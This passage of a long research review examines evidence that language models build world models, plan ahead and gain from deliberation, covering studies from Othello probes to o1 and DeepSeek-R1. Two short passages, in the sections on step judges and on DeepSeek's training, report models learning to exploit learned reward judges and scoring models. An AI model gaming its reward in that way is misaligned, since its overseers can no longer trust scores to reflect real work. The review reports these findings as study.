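The network had eight layers and the same basic design as GPT. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal moves from 93% to 0.01%. To check that it had not just memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without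 the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then recorded the 512 numbers that each layer produced after a move and trained probes to predict from them whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong when trained on an untrained network. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe might work out the board by itself.

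If a row has an empty square, then a white disc, then a black disc, Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row and would usually be illegal. Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the network's activity until the probe read such a disc as the other colour, then let the network finish its calculation with the list of moves unchanged. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, whereas the original predictions would have averaged 2.68. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have been copying what followed those boards in its training games.

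Li and colleagues needed a probe that was itself a small neural network, because a linear probe, which only adds up the numbers with fixed weights, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had been trained to detect a disc's colour, while the network records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a linear probe for colour would have to reverse its reading after every move, which it can't do. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right about 99.6% of squares. The network's encoding is efficient because the rules are the same for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, reports nearly identical accuracy.

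This is strong evidence that training a network to predict the next token can give it an accurate world model that controls its output. But Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it worked out the complete board. They suggest it may use a simpler method late in the game, when a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. If so, the network has shortcuts alongside its world model, and these may fail in unfamiliar positions.

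### Places and dates in Llama 2

Othello is an unusually easy case because its world has 64 squares and fixed rules, and the moves so far determine the board exactly. GPT-4's training text describes a vastly larger world, incompletely and often wrongly.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a world model in Llama 2, a family of ordinary language models that Meta had released that year. They fed the models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. In the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not been trained on. The share was only 36% for places within New York City, and 84% for the year in which a historical figure died.

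To test the country objection, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they trained the probe. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to a target's true location than the target's own predicted location was. This error rose from about 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. This suggests that the model had learned some geography beyond a list of countries, though Gurnee and Tegmark call it weak evidence.

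Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on a single neuron that responded to dates. Changing its activity changed the decade that a smaller Llama 2 model predicted for a famous song, film and book. This effect was much more limited than the Othello result, in which editing one square correctly changed the whole set of predicted moves. A map of places and dates does not by itself let a model predict events, and they acknowledge that it is only one of the "basic ingredients" of a causal world model.

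The map was more accurate in larger models. For New York City, the probe accounted for 22% of the variation in location in the smallest Llama 2 model and 36% in the largest. This is slight evidence against Bengio's claim (c), since the larger models had at least some of what the smaller ones lacked.

### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network's information about the world was coherent, whereas the Othello and Llama studies tested whether it was present. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each set of directions gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NE, E". One network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time,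 and nearly all of the next turns it predicted were legal.

Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal moves is a poor test of a world model. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

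A better test compares two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. Any continuation possible after one must be possible after the other. The network trained on shortest routes treated the two as equivalent only 10% of the time, and a network trained on random walks through the city did so 50% of the time. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they inserted random mistakes into correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just random mistakes.

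They then introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the share of rides that still followed real streets to the destination.

| Share of turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A driver with a map of Manhattan could easily handle one detour in a hundred turns. The shortest-route network looks like a clear case of intuition without a reliable world model, and counting its correct answers on ordinary routes would not have revealed the problem.

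The random-walk network was a more complicated case. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal activity and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. At intersections it had not seen in training, a probe correctly identified where a legal turn would lead 89% of the time. When they edited the network's record of the taxi's position to place the taxi next to its destination, the network usually chose the right turn from the new position.

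Its errors came from losing track of the current intersection. The network represents thousands of intersections with lists of only 1,600 numbers, so their codes overlap. The signal for the current intersection weakens late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, which hardly ever happened in training, and another intersection's code can then overpower it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a harsh version of the detour test, success rose only from 63% to 72%, so the weak signal explains only part of the failure.

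They also confirmed that the shortest-route network has a poor map. Its position could be read reliably at only 13% of intersections. For a third network, as large as the random-walk one but trained on slightly varied shortest routes, the figure was 17%. The kind of data made the difference, since random walks visit streets and turns that sensible routes avoid.

A network can therefore have an accurate world model and still behave unreliably. By Bengio and Hu's definition of reasoning, the random-walk network had the knowledge but was bad at inference. It is not clear that their proposed remedy, a separate world model, would have helped, because the network's map was already good.

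### Orbits without gravity

A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a network that predicts well also learns the underlying laws. Kepler predicted the planets' orbits from geometric patterns, but Newton's law of gravitation explained them and also applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions.

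Newton's force is proportional to the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't include the distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

The test is somewhat unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so positions alone provide little evidence of it. But the positions plainly show the distance, and a network that had learned anything like gravity should at least have used that. The result is good evidence for Bengio and Hu's worry that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a compact model. It is weaker evidence about language models, whose training text includes physics textbooks.

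Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They trained a network further to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on that board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept "enough of" the board to predict the next move. This is compatible with the earlier probe results, because a probe that is right about 99.6% of squares, with independent errors, will get all 64 right only about 77% of the time.

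### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

A world model is useful for planning only if the network looks ahead. Later forward passes can use intermediate results from earlier ones, so the computation for one token might also prepare for a later one. A plan could therefore exist inside the network without appearing in the text.

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built a substitute for parts of the network from 30 million units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word. They used this substitute to trace which features led to an output, and tested their conclusions by changing activity inside the real model.

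Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to find a rhyme only when it reached the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for a new word, such as "green", into 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time, and usually wrote a sensible line leading up to it.

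The same study found a short chain of reasoning within one pass. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time.

To add 36 and 59, Claude used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to determine that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. Asked how it had done this, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It could add but had no accurate information about how it did so, which is close to Bengio's complaint that language models could not look at their own thoughts.

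Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether Claude failed to plan in the rest or their tools missed the planning. Their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

### How general the planning is

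Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so other researchers turned to open models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with a simpler method. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, then added that difference to the model's activity at the end of a couplet's first line. The second line then usually ended in the new rhyme.

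By itself, this might only mean that Maar and colleagues had altered the model's record of how the first line sounded, in which case even a model that improvised would rhyme with the wrong sound. To check, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in that word again. It chose a word with the planned rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the rest of the second line had been leading up to that rhyme. They found signs of this even in models with about a billion parameters.

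Hanna and Ameisen (2026) are more cautious in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. For example, to choose "an" over "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must already represent "accountant". Of the five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-3 that they examined internally, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently. Smaller models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1". When writing couplets, even the large models often identified the rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead.

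Where the plan is stored also varies. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the larger models of three families, but concludes that whether a model uses the line break as a planning site depends on its size and design. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no sign of a plan there in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin calls this a limit on Anthropic's finding, not a refutation, because Claude is far larger.

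How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks that generated text from a formal grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while networks that searched for paths carried much more information about later steps.

On balance, there is good evidence that some language models plan a few words ahead within a single forward pass, and that this ability grows with scale. But choosing a rhyme is much easier than solving a Blocksworld problem, because several words would work and nearly any sentence will lead to one of them.

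### What this meant for the models of 2023

All of the planning studies on commercial or openly released models examined models that came out after 2023. At the end of 2023, the main evidence from inside networks was the work on Othello and Llama 2. That work supported claim (a), because it made it hard to argue that a network trained on prediction stores only familiar phrases. It also gave some support to Hinton's view that predicting well requires understanding.

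To challenge claim (b), researchers would have needed to find an accurate and reliable model of the situation steering a large language model's output. They had found one only in a network trained only on Othello. Llama 2 contained a rough map of places and dates, but there was little evidence of how it used them. Nobody outside OpenAI could probe GPT-4, because the company kept the model's connection strengths private.

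The closest substitute is a test of GPT-4's answers in a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues. Three people sit in three seats, and the model is given statements about who sits where. When the statements determined the full arrangement, GPT-4 solved every puzzle. But "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" implies the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so a model that tracks the seats should accept the same further statements after either. Given pairs of such equivalent lists, GPT-4 accepted the same further statements only 21% of the time.

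This measure is strict because accepting a single statement after the first list and rejecting it after the second counts as a failure. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network could fail the corresponding test while correctly representing that both routes led to the same intersection. GPT-4 may likewise have had the right seating plan but applied it inconsistently. The 21% is therefore evidence for claim (b), that its world model was unreliable, but not evidence that it had no world model.

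## Experiments that gave 2023 models time to deliberate

The network trained on random walks through Manhattan had a good map but still made illegal turns, and GPT-4 may have had the same problem with the seating puzzles. If a model's knowledge is better than its use of that knowledge, it should do better with more steps, more attempts or some way of checking its work. In 2022 and 2023 several groups tested this on existing models, mostly with little or no further training. Their results are the most direct evidence on claim (d) from those years, because a large gain from such a small addition would mean the gap was narrow.

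### Asking for the steps

The simplest way to give a model time to deliberate is to change the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) placed eight solved problems before each new one, either with only their answers or with the intermediate steps as well. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved problems gave only answers, but when they included the steps it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

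They tried three sizes of PaLM, a Google model, on GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems in words.

| Size of PaLM (parameters) | Bare answers in the prompt | Worked solutions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

This is a small test of claim (c). Giving worked solutions to the middle model raised its accuracy from 9.6% to 29.9%, while making it almost nine times larger raised it only to 17.9%. But the method also needed scale, since the smallest model gained nothing from it. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

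The content of the steps matters, not just the extra forward passes. Writing out steps raised another Google model's accuracy from 6.5% to 14.3%. When the researchers had it write a row of dots instead, which gave it more passes but recorded no intermediate results, it scored 6.4%. It scored 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the worked examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". The accuracy of a version of GPT-3 rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set of arithmetic problems. The same sentence, which was not tailored to any particular task, also helped with questions about dates and coin flips. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, however, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

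These gains came before GPT-4, however. In the 2023 tests of planning and changed rules, GPT-4 could write out its steps but still failed about two thirds of the block problems, so writing steps was not enough by itself. Developers have since trained models such as o1 to write long chains of thought unprompted, which makes it largely unnecessary to ask a model to think step by step.

### Searching through possible steps

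A chain of thought runs in one direction, so a bad first step can spoil the rest. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 consider several next steps at each point. Its main test was the Game of 24, in which a player uses each of four numbers once to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing.

With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the method works like this:

1. A prompt shows GPT-4 the numbers and asks for possible first equations. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
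2. A second prompt has GPT-4 rate each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to turn into 24. It does this three times per set, because a single rating is noisy.
3. An ordinary program keeps the five best-rated sets and drops the others. Ideally it drops 10, 13 and 13, from which nobody can make 24.
4. The program repeats this for the second and third equations. From 4, 4 and 10, GPT-4 can propose 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24.

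The solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). In this game the program carries five partial solutions forward, so it can lose some of them without ever going back. For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a version that follows the most promising option until GPT-4 rates a remaining clue as impossible, then returns to the previous state and tries another.

On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with the search. About 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after a first step such as "4 + 9".

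Choosing among steps helped more than repeated attempts did. The search solved about 50% more puzzles than 100 tries at writing a solution straight through, and it wrote slightly less text, about 5,500 tokens per puzzle against 6,700. If every puzzle were equally hard, a model that succeeds 4% of the time would solve 98% of them at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). GPT-4 solved only 49%, so for about half the puzzles it hardly ever found the solution by writing straight through.

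The search still depended on good intuition. GPT-3.5 solved only 19% using the search. When GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, the pair solved 64%, but with the roles reversed they solved 31%. These results fit Bengio's 2019 view that System 2 would have to run on top of a good System 1.

On the crosswords, the share of correct words rose from 16% to 60%, but was only 20% when the program could not backtrack. GPT-4's ratings were sometimes wrong. In one case, it treated the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda" and ruled out a correct line.

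The Game of 24 is unusually well suited to search, though. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), which used the same 100 puzzles and also found that tree search far outperformed ordinary prompts, counts nearly 13,000 possible expressions for any four numbers, few enough for a simple program to try them all. On 100 school arithmetic problems, where GPT-4 was already good, the search raised its score only from 86% to 90%. The search was also expensive, at 74 cents per Game of 24 puzzle according to Yao and colleagues. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of such additions, estimates that the program examined about 70 partial solutions per puzzle and called the model four times for each, or about 280 calls in total.

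Researchers have kept refining the method as a prompting technique. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) reimplements it in a general system for running such techniques and still uses the Game of 24 as an example.

### Asking a model to correct itself

In the search, GPT-4 rated its own partial solutions, and this helped. Several 2023 papers reported that having a model review its finished answer also helped, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that these gains disappeared under fair conditions.

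In one experiment, a model answered a question, was asked to find problems with its answer, and then answered again. On 200 school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day would spend $75 over 30 days if four yogurts cost $5. When asked to find problems with that answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a wrong answer.

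The earlier reports had looked better for three reasons, according to Huang and colleagues.

Some of the experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model tried again only if its answer was wrong, so its score could not fall. With this help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5%, and GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. Those questions have five options, so guessing blindly among the remaining options after each wrong answer would raise a score of 75.8% to about 88% in two more tries, which means nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain could have come from the key.

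Three copies of ChatGPT that criticised each other's answers over two rounds, producing nine answers per question, answered 83.0% of questions correctly. A majority vote among nine independent answers was correct on 88.2%.

The third problem was a poor first prompt. In one task the model had to write a text containing all of 20 to 30 given words, but this requirement was made clear only in the later feedback. When Huang and colleagues stated it in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, more than it had managed with the original prompt and self-correction. Self-correction then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

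Part of the drop in accuracy came from the prompt, since asking a model to "find problems" presupposes that there are some. When a neutral prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, to verify its answer, accuracy went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. But none of the wordings tested improved accuracy.

There was also very little to gain, because GPT-4 had already got 191 of the 200 arithmetic problems right. A reviewer that wrongly changed just 5% of the right answers would lose about ten, more than the nine it could gain by fixing every mistake. Self-correction therefore requires a model to recognize its own errors very reliably, which is the ability Bengio told Griffiths the machines lacked. The search can work with less reliable judgment. The model has an easier question to answer, such as whether 10, 13 and 13 can make 24, and because the search keeps five candidates,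 one bad rating doesn't necessarily ruin the result.

The title of *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) contradicts Huang and colleagues, but *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) still describes a "blind spot" in how models correct themselves.

### Training a judge of steps

If a model is a poor judge of its own reasoning, developers can train a better judge. OpenAI did this in May 2023, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) describe in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The usual method is to train the judge on many solutions, each labeled by whether it reached the right answer. If a 20-step solution ends in a wrong answer, the label doesn't show which step went wrong. The judge also learns to approve of solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

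OpenAI paid people to label the steps in GPT-4's solutions to mathematics problems as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first bad one. They labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. OpenAI trained a copy of GPT-4 on the labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of about 0.90, but if one of them is at 0.1 instead, the score drops to about 0.09.

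GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 hard problems, and a judge that rated each step chose one. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On more than 200 questions from recent exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the step judge reached 72.9% with 100 attempts per question, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two judges were trained on different data, but the step judge also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both on the same solutions.

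One problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. GPT-4 solved it about once in a thousand attempts, so perhaps two of its 1,860 solutions were right, and the judge picked a right one. GPT-4 had the knowledge to solve the problem, but would almost never have done so in a single attempt. The judge could also be wrong. In a problem where Alice and Bob exchange coloured balls, it accepted a solution that missed that Bob, after receiving a ball, has two of the same colour to choose from.

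OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced this work, says the company trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". This wording is easy to misread, because the labels trained only the model that judged the solutions. The GPT-4 model that wrote the solutions was trained on extra mathematical text, which improved its mathematical reasoning, and was taught to put one step on each line, but it was not rewarded for good steps. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left that out and called training the writer by reinforcement learning "a natural next step".

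Others have since made the labels cheaper. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers have generated labels automatically, extended judges of steps to models that act as agents, and trained judges with formal proof-checking tools instead of people. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains judges without an answer key. But using a judge to train a model is riskier than using it to choose among finished solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model rewarded by a learned judge can exploit the judge's quirks to score well without reasoning any better. A program that checks the final answer is much harder to exploit, which is one reason developers of reasoning models have relied so heavily on problems with checkable answers.

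### The experiment from Bengio's group

In October 2023, Bengio's own laboratory did train the model that writes the steps. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, with Hu as first author and Bengio as a co-author, reports the experiment. It was a modest first step towards the programme the two had sketched in March. The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-3.

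GPT-J had to add and subtract several whole numbers. It could use a calculator that filled in the result whenever the model wrote an equals sign, but the calculator handled only two numbers at a time, so the model had to put the sums in a useful order. For 7 − 3 + 5 − 2, the model might write 7 − 3 =, receive 4, write 4 + 5 =, receive 9, and write 9 − 2 =. Its training data had 50 examples with worked steps and 1,000 with only the answer, all with three or four numbers.

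The reward for a set of steps was the probability that the original GPT-J gave to the question, the steps and the answer together. As in any flow network, the aim was to produce each set of steps with probability proportional to its reward. The group compared this with the standard methods of imitating worked solutions and ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward.

| Share of sums solved | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (none in training) |
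|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 20 examples, no training | 35.5% | 21% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Flow-network training | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The gain is large, and it partly carried over to sums longer than any in training. But a problem with five small numbers and a calculator is easy, and 40.7% is far from reliable.

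Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, finding steps that the original GPT-J rated highly but that did not even use the calculator properly. Hu and his colleagues blame the reward, since GPT-J's ratings did not distinguish good steps from bad. Flow-network training worked better with this poor reward, but the result does not show how well reinforcement learning would work with a good one.

The group also had GPT-J write down its reasons before classifying sentences from film reviews as fact or opinion. With 10 labelled examples, the new method followed by some ordinary training reached 75.2% accuracy, against 64.3% for ordinary training alone. With 50 examples, both reached about 90%. This is consistent with a limit Goyal and Bengio acknowledged in 2020, that more data might shrink the advantage of good built-in assumptions.

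The experiment crudely separated the world model from inference, as Bengio and Hu had wanted, because one copy of GPT-J stayed fixed and supplied the rewards while another learned to find good steps. But the fixed copy had the same flaws as any language model, and the paper acknowledges that the method "improves inference but not the knowledge", so it does not correct made-up facts or misplaced confidence. The group expected the method to work at least as well on larger models, but lacked the resources to test any. *Proof Flow* (2024) later applied it to formal proofs, and suggested that it could reduce the computation needed for long searches like o1's by moving part of the work into training.

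### What a reader could infer at the end of 2023

A sceptic could reply that people had done much of the deliberating. Yao and colleagues split the Game of 24 into three steps, wrote the prompts for proposing and rating, and programmed the search. The model OpenAI used as a judge was trained on 800,000 human labels. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023), another method applied to the Game of 24, guided the search with separate networks trained on 1,225 such puzzles, so a good part of the judgement came from outside the language model.

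This is right about what GPT-4 could do by itself. A pupil who follows a textbook method is still reasoning, but she also has to know when to use it and notice when it isn't working, and in these experiments people handled both. So the experiments don't count against claim (b). If anything, they make it more precise, since they show that GPT-4's proposals were often good but that it lacked a reliable way to choose among them.

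The objection is much weaker against claim (d). The program in the Game of 24 only kept a list, while GPT-4 supplied every equation and every rating. People may be able to train into a model one year what they did by hand the year before. By December 2023, Yao and colleagues had publicly suggested training models on this kind of deliberate choice, OpenAI had named reinforcement learning as the next step, and Bengio's group had reported trying something similar on a small model.

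On claim (c), the evidence favoured Bengio's milder version. GPT-4 went from 4% to 74% with no new parameters, so something other than size was limiting it. But what was added was a procedure built around an ordinary language model, which is much closer to the "minor algorithmic changes" of his June FAQ than to the separate world model of March. The experiments also did not rule out Hinton's reported view that the basic ingredients were already known, because search, learned judges and reinforcement learning were all old ideas. Nobody had tested whether a much larger GPT-4 would have succeeded without the procedure.

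These experiments made Bengio's "matter of a few years" seem quite likely for mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a program can check the answer and so provide a reliable reward. The case was much weaker for questions without a checkable answer, because the experiments had not produced a good way to judge the answers, and GPT-4 had just made its own arithmetic worse by reviewing it.

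## The outcome: models trained to reason at length, 2024 to 2026

On 12 September 2024, less than fifteen months after Bengio published his FAQ, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. In 2023, researchers needed a separate program to make GPT-4 try several approaches and abandon the bad ones. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to try a different approach when one wasn't working, and to recognise and correct its mistakes.

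The most striking result was on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. On the 2024 exams, o1 solved 74% of the questions with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, solved 12% according to the announcement's main text and 9.3% according to its appendix. Taking a majority vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. Using a learned scoring function to choose from 1,000 attempts, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4 in 2023, raised it to 93%.

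The gains varied a great deal by subject.

| Correct answers, one attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| GPQA physics (graduate-level questions) | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| GPQA biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| MMLU (broad exam, largely of knowledge) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

GPT-4o did about equally well in physics and biology, but o1 scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics and only 8 points higher in biology. Physics questions tend to depend more on reasoning and less on knowing facts than biology questions do, so this is roughly what one would expect if GPT-4o already had most of the knowledge and o1 added deliberation. OpenAI also had people compare anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview to open-ended requests. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for mathematics, programming and data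 analysis, but not for some tasks that were mainly about language.

OpenAI did not disclose the size of either model, so these scores can't separate the effect of the new training from the effect of scale. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an experiment that could separate the two effects.

### How developers train a reasoning model

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, an ordinary language model that had learned only to predict text. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns a reward becomes more frequent, and called the result R1-Zero. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, each round of training had five steps:

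1. DeepSeek took 32 questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a single result or programming tasks with test cases.
2. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. The prompt told it to reason first and then answer, but gave no advice on how to reason.
3. A program gave each solution one reward for a correct final answer and another for the required format.
4. The program compared each solution's reward with the average for the 16 solutions to the same question, and divided the difference by their standard deviation.
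5. DeepSeek adjusted the network to make the text of the better solutions more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable, with a limit on how far one round could move it.

DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times, which comes to about 5.3 million solutions.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions to a question are right, and ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If only one solution is right, it scores 3.87, so a rare success has a much bigger effect than a common one. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the question contributes nothing.

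The method therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds by itself. Before the training, the model solved 15.6% of the AIME questions. If every question were equally hard, 16 attempts at that rate would include at least one success about 93% of the time. For a model that succeeded once in a thousand attempts, the figure would be under 2%. Ran-Milo and colleagues analysed the same problem when they proved that their small network learns practically nothing without some easy puzzles. The need for some initial success also supports Bengio's view that System 2 needs a good System 1.

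By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME questions with one attempt and 86.7% with a vote among 16 attempts. Its solutions had grown from short answers to hundreds or thousands of tokens, in which it checked results and tried alternatives. While solving one algebra problem, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" and started reworking the steps. The word "wait" then suddenly became more common in its solutions. Accuracy was rising too, so at least some of the extra text was useful, although a model could write "wait" without checking anything.

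At round 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens, and both the length and the score jumped. DeepSeek's claim that the growth in length came solely from the model's own adaptation therefore isn't quite right.

The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, not on the reasoning. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned judge for reasoning problems, such as the one OpenAI had trained in 2023, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training. It relied instead on a program that checks answers, which is harder to exploit but works only on problems whose answers can be checked.

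R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the public model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the network on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the model slightly worse at solving problems. In a later stage, DeepSeek used models trained to score helpfulness and safety for general questions, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 rounds, because R1 began to exploit the scoring when it was used for longer.

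R1-Zero is close to a clean test of Bengio's claim (c). A change in training raised the model's score from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its design and number of connections stayed the same. Leaked exam questions can't easily explain the rise, since they would have helped the original model as well. The test is incomplete because DeepSeek did not build a much larger model with ordinary training to see whether it would have done equally well. Still, the experiment shows that in this case a model of the existing size could do far better than it had with ordinary training.

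### How long a task the models can finish

Exams are a poor way to follow progress over several years, because models soon get nearly everything right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks that models can finish. It times human experts on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. Task length here means how long people need for the task, not how long the model runs.

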